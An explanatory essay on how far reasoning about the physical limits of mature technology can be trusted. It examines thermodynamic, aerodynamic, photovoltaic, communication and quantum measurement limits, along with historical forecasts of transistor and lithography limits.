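# How reliable is reasoning about the physical limits of mature technology?

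## What is a claim about the limits of mature technology?

Physicists and engineers have long tried to work out what machines could ever do, often well before anyone could build them. Their claims take two forms. An upper bound is a claim that no device of a stated kind can exceed a given performance. A feasibility argument is a claim, supported by a design and calculations, that a device nobody can yet build would work.

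The Abbe diffraction limit in optics is a well-known upper bound. It says that a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. With the best lenses, the smallest spot is the wavelength divided by 2.8, or about 69 nanometres for the chip industry's 193-nanometre lasers. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how chipmakers still printed finer features with the same lasers by lighting the stencil asymmetrically and distorting its edges until the blurred image came out right. In *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler made a feasibility argument for machines built with atomic precision. He calculated how his designs for bearings, gears, computers and whole factories would behave, though nobody could make them.

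A bound covers every device of its kind, so a single route that its author overlooked can disprove it. A design has to succeed only once, but all of its parts have to work together, and one overlooked obstacle can keep it from working. A critic may therefore accept all of a designer's physics and still doubt the machine. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones granted that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break physical laws, but still saw difficulties.

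### Mature technology

Mature technology is technology developed about as far as physical law allows, whenever that may be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into AI strategy and calls it "technological maturity". In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, and asks what they would do with their lives once nobody needed their labour. In this scenario, even human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity.

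Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that we may be able to predict technology's end state even though forecasts of the next decade are poor. He compares this to a traveller: nobody may be able to say where she will be after one hour, but everyone can be fairly sure that she will have arrived after five. His argument relies on the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that as long as research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The reasoning is that people will later reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or that better instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

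Bostrom also gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be possible but too hard to develop in any amount of time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Drexler puts the conjecture more bluntly in the first of two laws printed in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law."

Neither statement follows from physics. A calculation can at best show that something is possible. Concluding that it will exist requires the conjecture, or something like it, as a further premise. That premise is hard to test because, whatever people have failed to build by a given year, a defender can always reply that they may build it later.

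### Possible, affordable, and by when

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish whether a device is possible, whether anyone could afford it, and whether it will exist by a given date. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) argued that the point of studying Drexler's machines was to learn that they are possible, not to predict that they will be built. He considered costs separately, in what he called exploratory business plans. One of his was for mining gold on Mars, assuming somebody finds good ore there.

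Cost can determine which physically possible technology gets used. In *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, which takes the chips of 1982 as its baseline, Meindl pointed out that gallium arsenide or indium phosphide should in theory work better than silicon, because charge moves through them more readily. Silicon dominated the industry anyway, for what he called "overwhelming practical reasons".

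Dates are a separate source of error. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing, which Markov cites as a case of excessive optimism, forecast 50 physical qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) by 2012. Machines of that size did arrive, but later in the decade. Someone scoring the roadmap therefore has to decide whether its claim was that such machines were possible or that they would exist by 2012.

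### Five kinds of argument

Arguments about mature technology differ in what their authors feed into them, and this largely determines what can go wrong.

| Kind of argument | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Law-based limit | A general physical or mathematical law, and a definition of the task | An upper bound on every device that does the task |
| Device-level limit | A model of one kind of device, with its materials and design held fixed | An upper bound on that kind of device |
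| Unproved mathematical conjecture | An abstract model of computation, and a long failure to find fast methods | An upper bound on every program, provided the conjecture is true |
| Feasibility design | Well-tested physics, a specified structure and safety margins | A lower bound on what is possible |
| Example from nature | An organism or natural process that already does the job | A lower bound on what is possible |

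A law-based limit is attractive because it can be derived from little information. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, for instance, depends only on the two temperatures between which the engine works. *Physical Limits of Computing*, a text from the University of Florida, defends this style of reasoning for computers, arguing that basic principles yield firm upper bounds without reference to any particular technology. It adds that knowing a limit is useful because it indicates where to look for a way around it.

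A device-level limit requires much more information to derive and applies much more narrowly. Meindl modelled the field-effect transistor, the switch from which chipmakers build processors, and asked how short its channel could become before leakage current kept the circuit from working properly. With conservative design margins, he got about 0.2 microns for one common family of logic gates, and he noted that more aggressive designs would give smaller figures. The limit therefore depended on design choices that later engineers could change, as well as on the properties of silicon.

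Some claims about limits rest on unproved conjectures, which could turn out to be false. The best known is P≠NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that fast. If the conjecture is true, then for some problems with easily checked answers, no method is fast on every input, and faster chips do not change that. Markov writes that relying on such limits "requires faith", and adds that the computer scientist Donald Knuth does not share it. Some of these conjectures also apply only to ordinary computers, and a machine built on different physics can avoid the limits they imply. In theory, for example, a quantum computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time.

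Feasibility designs have an advantage over ordinary engineering. Drexler, who calls the practice exploratory engineering, explained it in Nanowerk (2013). A designer who does not have to build the thing with present methods can choose structures that present methods can analyse with confidence. The designer can also give up performance for larger margins, so that the calculated figure is a conservative lower bound. Szabo, who used the older name "theoretical applied science", added the requirement that the physics be mature. Wormholes do not meet it because their theory is too new, and good long-range weather forecasting does not because it would first need a scientific discovery.

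A model of a machine can leave something out even when the physical laws behind it are secure, so Szabo went too far in concluding that no new discovery would invalidate designs that obey the rule. Drexler gave whole chapters to energy dissipation and to errors and damage, including radiation damage, but any such list can omit a problem that nobody thought of. Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that the method will not always give a definitive yes or no but is arguably the best one available.

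An example from nature avoids the problem of the missing item, because the thing already works. Living cells are full of molecular machinery, so molecular machinery is possible. Soft Machines discusses the suggestion that engineers might apply the operating principles of cell biology in synthetic materials. But a cell only shows what proteins can do in warm water, and an engineer still needs calculation to extend the conclusion to another material in a vacuum. Organisms also don't set an upper limit on what technology can do. Markov recalls that researchers once used live viruses to pattern materials at very small scales, but chipmaking with light has since overtaken them. Known virus particles are more than 20 nanometres across, and the industry had by then reached what it called the 14-nanometre generation.

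### Meindl's ladder

Meindl also arranged the limits on chips in five levels, where each level is subject to the restrictions of all those below it. Writers on computing still use this scheme to sort upper bounds.

Fundamental limits are at the bottom, and Meindl called them "immutable laws of nature". Random thermal motion, for example, means that a reliable switch must use several times kT of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Material limits come next and depend on composition. For example, electrons in silicon have a maximum speed, and silicon can withstand only a certain electric field. Device limits depend on the transistor's shape as well as its material. Circuit limits apply to transistors and wires working together. Meindl thought this was the right level for predicting how small components could become, because it describes a device in its working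 surroundings, "not in sterile isolation". System limits, at the top, involve architecture, instruction sets, algorithms and uses. He considered them the most numerous, the vaguest and the most important, because they include the effects of all the limits below them.

Each level has a theoretical and a practical side. In theory, a switch can use less energy as the temperature falls, but in practice this is limited by how cold anyone can afford to keep a computer. There is also a theoretical minimum length for a working transistor's channel, which manufacturers may never reach because they cannot print lines that fine. Meindl added limits by analogy, comparing silicon's place in the information revolution with iron's in the industrial one and arguing that technologies often follow the same S-shaped growth curve. Such a comparison may help planners, but it is based on a historical pattern rather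 than physics.

Markov's review gives a reason for caution about reading the ladder as a ranking by reliability, with the firmest limits at the bottom. Markov used the five levels as the rows of a table of known limits, and put Abbe's diffraction limit in the fundamental row, beside Landauer's and Heisenberg's. Chipmakers got past the 69-nanometre figure anyway. Abbe's law still holds, but it concerns the size of a focused spot, and that size did not determine the finest pattern that anyone could print on silicon. This is circumvention, which means reaching the goal by a route to which the limit does not apply, while the limit itself stays true.

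### Loose limits and tight ones

A limit is tight if real devices can come close to it, and loose if other obstacles stop them far short. Markov reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, space, design effort and algorithms with this distinction in mind. In general, he found that engineers often circumvent the limits on technologies already in use, that first-principles limits on energy and power are very loose, and that reasonably tight limits are rare.

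The Landauer limit is an example of a "very loose" limit. It is the minimum heat that a device releases when it erases one bit, kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature that is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of a billion logic gates on a chip erased a bit three billion times a second, the minimum would be less than a hundredth of a watt. Chips in 2014 gave off as much as 100 watts, roughly 10,000 times as much, so the limit did not constrain designers trying to cool them. Still more general bounds are also loose. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 or 600 years, whereas the industry consensus at the time was 10 to 20.

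The tight limit he did find concerns parallel computing and comes from a four-page paper that Fisher published in 1988. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a processor can receive results only from processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip there are about t² of those, and each has had at most t steps to work, so the total work that can contribute to the answer is about t³. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about the cube root of T steps on a flat array, however many processors it has, and the fourth root in three dimensions. Leaving constants aside, a job of 10¹² steps cannot finish in fewer than about 10,000 steps on a flat array, or 1,000 on a three-dimensional one.

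Markov calls this bound reasonably tight because communication limits the performance of real computers. Wires account for most of the delay in a modern circuit, and a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle. This is good evidence that Fisher identified the right obstacle, but weaker evidence that machines come near his figure.

The three findings are also one expert's reading of examples he chose himself. Markov did not count how many limits fell and how many stood, so "often" and "rare" are impressions. The findings do make sense together, though. A limit derived without considering materials, wires and cooling applies to every conceivable machine, and therefore tends to be far above what any of them can achieve. Including the wires and cooling brings the limit closer to what engineers are currently building, but it then applies only to a particular design, which they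 can change. Fisher's argument holds up better than most because signal delay affects every machine and is also one of the main practical obstacles.

### Judging a past claim

Philosophers of physics have studied "no-go theorems", which are similar to upper bounds. A no-go theorem is a proof that physical theory cannot do a particular thing. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such a proof into a goal, a set of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework in which the derivation takes place. The proof establishes only that these parts conflict, sometimes together with background physics that everyone accepts. Physicists have tended to conclude that the goal is impossible, although the mistake might be in any of the other parts. The same division leads to three questions to ask of an old claim about technology.

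One question about a claimed limit is whether its derivation is valid, and that can take a long time to settle. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no theory of hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Three years later Grete Hermann objected that he had assumed what he set out to prove, but hardly anyone noticed. Physicists were still citing the proof as decisive in 1963. John Bell rejected it in 1966, and a philosopher was still defending a version of it in 2010.

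A valid derivation may rest on assumptions that do not cover the approaches people later take. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time could not combine, except trivially, with the symmetries that relate one type of particle to another. Work on the problem largely stopped, but within seven years three separate groups had combined them. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that the symmetries must be described by an ordinary Lie algebra, and the three groups used a more general structure that mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. Dardashti notes that none of the groups had set out to get around the theorem, and that their first papers did not mention it. For a feasibility design, the corresponding question is whether the model included the obstacles that builders later met.

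Finally, a claim may rule out a demanding goal but leave open the easier one people wanted. Dardashti warns that vagueness about the goal can cause confusion about which goals have been ruled out. Alan Turing, for example, proved that no program can determine, for every program it might receive, whether that program will ever halt. The proof is sound, and it also applies to quantum computers. But a programmer usually wants to know whether one particular program halts, and Markov remarks that software developers settle that question during ordinary code reviews.

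## Have limits drawn from basic physical laws held?

Upper limits derived from general physical laws should be the most secure kind, and several are old enough to check. Sadi Carnot published his limit on heat engines in 1824, Albert Betz his limit on wind turbines in 1920, Claude Shannon his limit on communication in 1948, and William Shockley and Hans Queisser theirs on solar cells in 1961. Engineers have been trying to get closer to these limits ever since. Physicists also derived a limit on how precisely anyone can track an object's position, and a working observatory has now exceeded that precision.

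### Heat engines

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Under Carnot's limit, the share turned into work cannot exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin. With gas at 1,800 K, roughly the temperature inside a large modern gas turbine, and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/1,800, or 83%.

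The derivation uses the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls. Heat Q leaving a body at temperature T takes entropy Q/T with it. An engine that draws heat Qh from a hot side at temperature Th must therefore pass at least Qh/Th of entropy to the cold side at temperature Tc, which means releasing at least Qh × Tc/Th of heat there. Only the remaining heat can become work. The argument does not depend on whether the engine has pistons or blades, or on what fluid runs through it, so the limit has held through two centuries of new engines.

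The most efficient large heat engines are combined-cycle gas plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the leftover heat to make steam for a second, as an engineer explained to GE Reports. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports that Siemens reached 60.75% at Irsching in Bavaria, up from 58.5% for the turbine's previous generation. The Bouchain plant in France reached 62.22% in 2016, and GE (2018) announced 63.08% at Nishi-Nagoya in Japan, though that was a gross figure, which leaves out the electricity the plant itself uses. Enlit World reports a Guinness record of 64.18% at Keadby 2 in England, verified in May 2024. After Bouchain, the head of GE's gas power business told Modern Power Systems to expect "a march to 65% by the beginning of the next decade". None of these plants exceeded Carnot's limit, but the 2024 record still fell short of GE's forecast.

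Less efficiency remains to be gained than the gap between 64% and 83% suggests. Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat enters at the top temperature, but a gas turbine heats its air gradually, starting from the temperature T₁ at which it leaves the compressor. If the air's heat capacity is constant, the same entropy argument gives a ceiling of 1 − Tc ln(Th/T₁)/(Th − T₁), which is about 74% when T₁ is 700 K.

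Carnot's limit does not apply to fuel cells, because they turn chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat. Thermodynamics also limits their efficiency, but that limit is given by a different formula.

### Wind turbines

Betz asked what fraction of the wind's power a rotor can capture over the area it sweeps. A rotor that did not slow the air would take no energy from it, and one that stopped the air would block the flow, so the best design slows the air only partly.

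If the rotor slows the wind by a fraction a, air passes through it at (1 − a) times the original wind speed. Conservation of momentum and energy imply that the air far downstream moves at (1 − 2a) times the original speed. The force on the rotor is the mass of air passing each second, proportional to (1 − a), times the speed the air loses, proportional to 2a. Power is this force times the air's speed at the rotor, which adds another factor of (1 − a). The rotor therefore captures a share of the undisturbed wind's power equal to 4a(1 − a)². This share is greatest when a is one third, at 16/27, or 59.3%.

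Large modern turbines usually peak at 45% to 50% of the wind's energy. They fall short of Betz's limit because of drag on the blades, the spin they give the air behind them and leakage around the blade tips, none of which Betz's calculation includes.

The calculation also relies on assumptions beyond the conservation laws. Betz treated the rotor as a thin porous disc and the flow as one-dimensional, and assumed that the pressure behind the rotor recovers fully to that of the surrounding air. Liew, Heck and Howland (2024), in *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*, dropped the pressure assumption. In their model, the pressure in the wake stays low and the turbine gains a little energy from the difference. This raises the maximum share to 59.84%, at a = 0.345, about 1% above Betz's figure. The model closely matched detailed simulations of an idealised disc,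 but they did not test it against a turbine in the field.

The correction is much larger for heavily loaded rotors. The classical theory fails once the induction factor *a* is about 10% above Betz's optimum, and when *a* exceeds one half it predicts a wake that flows backwards. Engineers have relied on fitted formulas in that range for decades.

Betz also assumed open air on every side, so his 16/27 limit was not derived for a tidal turbine that fills much of a narrow channel. Water cannot easily go around such a turbine, so more of it has to pass through the rotor. *An analytical model for rotors in confined flow across operating regimes* (2026) reproduces the resulting rise in both thrust and power as the rotor blocks more of the channel.

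The change to Betz's figure is small for an ordinary turbine in open air, but it arose because this supposedly basic limit had relied for a century on a simplification about fluid flow.

### Solar cells

An ordinary solar cell has a single junction, made of a semiconductor with one band gap. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. Photons with less energy than the gap pass through unused. A photon with more energy frees one electron, and the surplus turns into heat. A small gap therefore wastes much of the energy in blue light, while a large gap leaves infrared light unused.

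Shockley and Queisser added a further loss. Anything that absorbs light also emits it, and a solar cell's emission rises steeply with its voltage. Their method, called detailed balance, counts photons in and photons out. The current per unit area is

J = q[F − F₀ exp(qV/kT)],

where q is the electron's charge, F the rate at which usable photons arrive, F₀ the rate at which the cell would emit photons with no voltage across it, V the voltage and T the cell's temperature. The power output is J times V. The last step is to find the voltage that makes this largest, divide by the power of the incoming sunlight, and repeat for every band gap.

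The best band gap, about 1.3 electronvolts, gives a maximum efficiency of 33.7%, the limit quoted in pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*. Shockley and Queisser used the same method in 1961 but got 30%, partly because they modelled the Sun as a black body instead of using the spectrum of sunlight that reaches the ground.

Single-junction cells have come close to the limit without passing it. *Detailed Balance (DB) Charts*, maintained by the Dutch physics institute AMOLF, plots the best cell in each material against the limit. Gallium arsenide has the highest efficiency, 29.1%, unchanged since 2019. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reports the newest silicon result, from September. Silicon also has a tighter limit, usually put at about 29.4%, because its electrons lose energy in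 collisions with one another as well as by emitting light. This is a material limit in Meindl's scheme, and the Longi cell reaches about 96% of it.

A tandem cell gets past 33.7% by stacking two junctions. The upper junction has a large band gap and converts blue light at a high voltage. The light it cannot use passes to a lower junction with a smaller gap. Most recent tandems put a perovskite, one of a family of crystals that are cheap to deposit in thin layers, on top of silicon. According to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, LONGi's tandems went from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026. These are small cells, but a larger one of 261 square centimetres reached 34.3%. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists a small module with three junctions at 34.4%, the record for any module that does not concentrate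 sunlight.

None of this refutes Shockley and Queisser, whose limit applies to a single junction and not to solar panels in general. Their detailed-balance reasoning still holds for each junction in the stack, and the same reasoning gives a limit of up to 43% for a silicon layer and a perovskite layer together.

Tandem cells are one way past the 33.7% figure, and reducing the light that a cell emits may be another. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Scientists announce solar panel breakthrough* described work at ICFO, a photonics institute in Barcelona, on suppressing the faint infrared glow that solar cells give off, which is the emission term in the equation above. The figure assumes that the cell radiates in every direction from its front, even though sunlight reaches it from one small disc in the sky, so a single-junction cell that emitted less could in theory exceed it. TechRadar gave 43%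 as a level the approach might move towards, not as a measured record.

### Communication

Shannon's limit is the highest rate at which a channel can carry data with almost no errors. If the channel has bandwidth B in hertz, signal power S and random noise of power N, the limit in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

A one-megahertz channel whose signal is 15 times as strong as its noise can carry four million bits a second.

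The formula can be explained geometrically. A message of n samples is a point in n-dimensional space, and noise shifts it to another point within a small ball around it, whose radius is proportional to √N. All the signals that could arrive lie inside a larger ball, whose radius is proportional to √(S + N). For the receiver to tell messages apart, their noise balls must hardly overlap, and about (1 + S/N)^(n/2) such balls fit inside the larger one. Choosing one of that many messages conveys (n/2) log₂(1 + S/N) bits. Since a channel of bandwidth B carries 2B independent samples a second, the rate is C.

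Unlike Betz, Shannon also proved that his limit was attainable in principle. If the messages are long enough, a code chosen at random will almost certainly work at any rate below C. But the proof did not give engineers a code they could use, because a decoder for a random code with k bits of data might have to compare the received signal with all 2ᵏ possible messages.

Finding practical codes took about half a century. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) measures the remaining gap in decibels (10 decibels is a factor of ten, and 3 decibels is a factor of about two). Without any coding, a simple binary signal with one wrong bit in 100,000 needs 7.8 decibels more than Shannon's minimum, or about six times the power. For the first few decades, most researchers worked on algebraic codes, which make valid messages as different from one another as possible. The usual decoders first rounded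 every received sample to 0 or 1, which discarded information about how certain each sample was and raised the power needed by 2 to 3 decibels.

Some researchers tried sequential decoding, which searches for the message step by step. It becomes infeasible above a rate below Shannon's limit, which *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015) calls the "computational cutoff rate". This rate limited one family of decoders, though an engineer at the time could easily have mistaken it for the real limit. The codes that finally closed the gap to Shannon's limit used a different family of decoders.

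Turbo codes appeared in 1993. The encoder sends the data with two sets of check bits, the second computed after shuffling the data. At the receiving end, two decoders, one for each set, exchange their estimates of every bit until the estimates settle. Costello and Forney report that the original turbo code came within about 0.7 decibels of the Shannon limit.

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes then came even closer to Shannon's limit. Robert Gallager invented them in the 1960s, but they were too complex for the hardware of the time, and coding theorists ignored them for about thirty years. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes one whose theoretical threshold is 0.0045 decibels from the limit, or about 0.1% in power. In simulation, with blocks of ten million bits, a related code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%. Few users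 would wait for a block that long, and codes for short messages have a wider gap because Shannon's proof allows unlimited delay.

Modern radio links exceed B log₂(1 + S/N) in a given band by using several antennas at each end. This effectively creates several channels in the same band, and Shannon's theory also gives their combined capacity.

### Tracking a mirror

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects gravitational waves by using laser light to compare the lengths of two arms. Each arm is four kilometres long, with a mirror at either end. A passing wave changes the lengths by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. At that scale, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle matters even for LIGO's 40-kilogram mirrors.

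Jia, Xu and colleagues derive the standard quantum limit in a few lines in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector*. Measuring a mirror's position to within Δx disturbs its momentum by at least ħ/(2Δx), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. After a time t, that disturbance makes the position of a mirror of mass m uncertain by a further ħt/(2mΔx). A more precise first measurement therefore makes the result of a second measurement at time t less certain. The standard quantum limit is the value of Δx at which the two uncertainties are equal, √(ħt/2m).

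In LIGO, the trade-off depends on the laser's power. Photons arrive at random, which blurs the reading, and they push the mirrors at random, which changes the positions the instrument measures. More light reduces the blur but increases the pushing. If K is the strength of the coupling between light and mirrors, the total quantum noise power is proportional to K + 1/K. This sum is smallest when K equals 1, where the noise is exactly at the limit.

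Adding the two terms this way assumes that the photons are uncorrelated, so that the blur and the pushing vary independently. Heisenberg's principle does not require this. Theorists had pointed out by 1983 that correlations between the light and the mirrors would let an interferometer go below the limit. Squeezed light, whose photons come in correlated pairs, provides these correlations. The pairing reduces the uncertainty in one property of the light wave and increases it in another.

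The pushing dominates at low frequencies and the blur at high ones, and each calls for a different kind of squeezing. An experiment published in 2020 went below the limit between 30 and 50 hertz but made the detector noisier overall. LIGO's engineers then added a 300-metre optical cavity that changes the squeezing with frequency. With it, Jia and colleagues found that quantum noise in the detector at Livingston, Louisiana, was below the limit from 35 to 75 hertz. Near 50 hertz, the noise was 3 decibels below the limit, or half the power.

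The team had to infer that figure because ordinary noise at these frequencies was twice as large in amplitude as the quantum noise. They estimated the ordinary noise by subtracting a model of the quantum noise from measurements with the squeezing off, then subtracted that estimate from measurements with the squeezing on. The result depends on the model, which they constrained by matching it to data from 11 different squeezing settings. The figure covers only the quantum part of the noise, but so does the limit.

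Squeezing also has a limit, because ordinary uncorrelated noise replaces any squeezed light that the instrument loses. If a tenth of the light is lost, even perfect squeezing cannot reduce the noise by more than 10 decibels. According to *Transverse Mode Control in Quantum Enhanced Interferometers* (2023), detectors were operating with about 6 decibels of squeezing, while the best laboratory experiments had reached 15.

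### Where the mistakes lay

The theorems have held, and nobody has built a heat engine that beats Carnot's limit or a code that beats Shannon's. The tandem cells and LIGO did exceed well-known figures, but with devices that the derivations did not describe. Chipmakers did much the same with Abbe's diffraction limit. The mistake was to quote the number without its conditions, which is easier to do when a limit has a name like "standard quantum limit". *A High-Finesse Suspended Interferometric Sensor for Macroscopic Quantum Mechanics with Femtometre Sensitivity* (2024) states explicitly that this limit is not fundamental to every interferometer.

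The limits differ in how much they assume. Carnot's limit depends only on the second law and the definition of a heat engine, so the only way around it is to use something other than a heat engine. Betz's limit also depends on a model of how air flows, and the standard quantum limit assumes a particular kind of light. Each added assumption gives later engineers another possible way around a limit, but these assumptions were often visible long before anyone exploited them. Theorists described a way around the standard quantum limit four decades before LIGO used it across a broad band, and anyone who understood why a solar cell with a single band gap wastes light could see the case for using two.

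Some of the limits also became engineering targets. Coding researchers report their results as a distance from Shannon's limit, and solar researchers plot theirs as a fraction of the Shockley-Queisser limit. A tight limit helps engineers decide where to work. With 0.04 decibels left to gain, a better code could save only about 1% of a transmitter's power, so designers who want much more capacity need extra antennas or bandwidth.

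A handful of famous cases cannot show how often limits based on physical law hold, because textbooks include the limits that survived and omit most of those that failed. The cases are better evidence of how people misuse sound limits.

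## How did predicted limits on chips and disks fare?

Carnot's and Shannon's limits apply to whole classes of machines. Engineers in the chip and disk industries have calculated limits for particular products, and often predicted when the products would reach them. Most of their forecasts of minimum size or maximum density proved too pessimistic, while their forecasts of clock speed proved far too optimistic.

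### The smallest transistor

In a processor's transistors, a channel of silicon joins two terminals, the source and the drain. A voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the current through the channel on and off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Engineers call it the gate oxide because for decades it was made of silicon dioxide.

*Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1971) calculated how small such a transistor could get. It found that two kinds of failure set the limit, punch-through and oxide breakdown. Punch-through happens because the source and drain are each surrounded by a zone empty of mobile charge. If the channel is too short, the zones meet and current flows whatever the gate does. Adding impurities to the silicon shrinks the zones, but the gate then needs a stronger field to switch the transistor on, which requires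 a thinner oxide. If the field across the oxide becomes too strong, the oxide breaks down. The smallest transistor is the one that just avoids both failures.

The predicted channel was a few tenths of a micron long (a micron is 1,000 nanometres), a tenth of the length of the smallest at the time. A chip could hold 10 million to 100 million such transistors per square centimetre. This was a bold claim in 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor had about 20,000 per square centimetre. The limit assumed silicon, silicon dioxide and a flat channel. It also depended on the operating voltage, because a lower voltage makes both failures less likely, and manufacturers later cut the voltage from 5 volts to about 1. Today's densest processors have more than 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, over 100 times the upper estimate.

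*MOS Scaling*, a 1998 paper by the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr, predicted that conventional transistors would reach their limits in 2002. Gates were by then about 0.1 microns long, already shorter than the 0.2-micron channel that Meindl had calculated in the 1980s. The engineers' main concern was tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons leak through a very thin insulator. They set the limit at the point where this leakage would equal the current that flowed from source to drain when the transistor was off, about one nanoampere per micron of width. For a 0.1-micron gate at 1 volt, the insulating oxide could therefore be no thinner than 1.6 nanometres. The charge on either side sits slightly back from the oxide, which adds 0.7 nanometres to its electrical thickness and gives their figure of 2.3 nanometres.

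A minimum oxide thickness implied a minimum gate length, because the gate loses control of the channel if the oxide is too thick for the channel's length. For about 20 years, Intel had kept the channel length at roughly 45 times the oxide thickness. Thompson and colleagues put the shortest workable gate at 0.10 microns and expected the industry's "0.13-micron" generation to reach it.

Intel passed both figures without changing the insulator. Its 2003 chips had an oxide 1.2 nanometres thick and gates about 50 nanometres long, and by 2005 its gates were 35 nanometres long. The engineers had been right about tunnelling, but Intel accepted far more leakage than one nanoampere per micron and strained the silicon crystal so that charge moved through it faster. The supposed limit had included a judgement about how much leakage customers would tolerate.

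The oxide did stop getting thinner at 1.2 nanometres, and Intel then replaced it. A gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. A material with five times the constant of silicon dioxide can therefore be five times as thick and give the gate the same control, while far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Thompson and colleagues had recommended this approach, although they found problems with every material they considered. Most of the materials needed a metal gate, and the obvious metal, tungsten, made short transistors leak. In 2007 Intel used a hafnium compound, which Thompson and colleagues had not listed, with a different gate metal for each of the two types of transistor on a chip.

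Fin-shaped transistors followed in 2011. The gate of a flat transistor acts on the channel only from above. In a fin-shaped transistor, the channel is a thin upright ridge and the gate covers three sides of it, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. The source and drain can then be closer together before current leaks between them. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

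Thompson and colleagues had called their figures limits for "conventional" devices. For those devices, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about three, since Intel's gates over silicon dioxide eventually shrank to roughly 35 nanometres. As a limit for all devices, it would have been much further off.

### Printing with light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and focusing the image on a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Diffraction blurs the image, and the smallest feature that comes out is

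R = k₁λ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA is the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light it collects. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist and the mask.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why experts kept misjudging the limit of optical lithography. She drew on her doctoral research, which covered every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and included interviews with more than a hundred people. She found that experts had been confidently predicting the technology's end since 1977. In the late 1970s they put its limit at about 1.4 microns and expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it before 1990. By the time she wrote, they had lowered their estimate to 0.2 microns and expected the replacement in the late 1990s.

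The 1.4-micron figure came from setting k₁ to 1, the numerical aperture (NA) to 0.167 and the wavelength to 240 nanometres in the formula. (Henderson calls this wavelength the "i-line" of the lamps then in use, but that line is at 365 nanometres, so her reconstruction may be slightly off.) A wider lens gives a sharper image but a smaller depth of focus, about 0.5λ/NA². Because wafers are never perfectly flat, manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the feature size. With k₁ at 1, that requires 0.5λ/NA² to be at least 3λ/NA, so NA cannot exceed one sixth, or about 0.167.

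None of the three values lasted:

| Case | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecast, late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Wider lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| Wider lenses and the best laboratory resists, early 1990s | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| 193 nm laser with water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 10 |

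Lenses improved more than predicted partly because the forecasters had assumed a machine that used mirrors, whose aperture is hard to increase. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978, and Nikon and Canon soon entered the business with better ones. Chip manufacturers also learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size rather than three times it, which raised the permissible aperture from one sixth to one half. Better resists and process control reduced k₁.

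Henderson attributes the errors to how a mature industry stores its knowledge. After years of improving the same design, engineers no longer noticed their assumptions about lenses, resists and customers, and they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that such a forecast can fulfil itself by diverting money to rival technologies. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The forecast didn't come true in this case because the rivals had trouble too. X-ray machines designed for features of 1 to 1.5 microns eventually had to offer 0.1 microns to be worth buying, and nobody could make good enough masks. If the X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have said that the physics of light had made the change inevitable.

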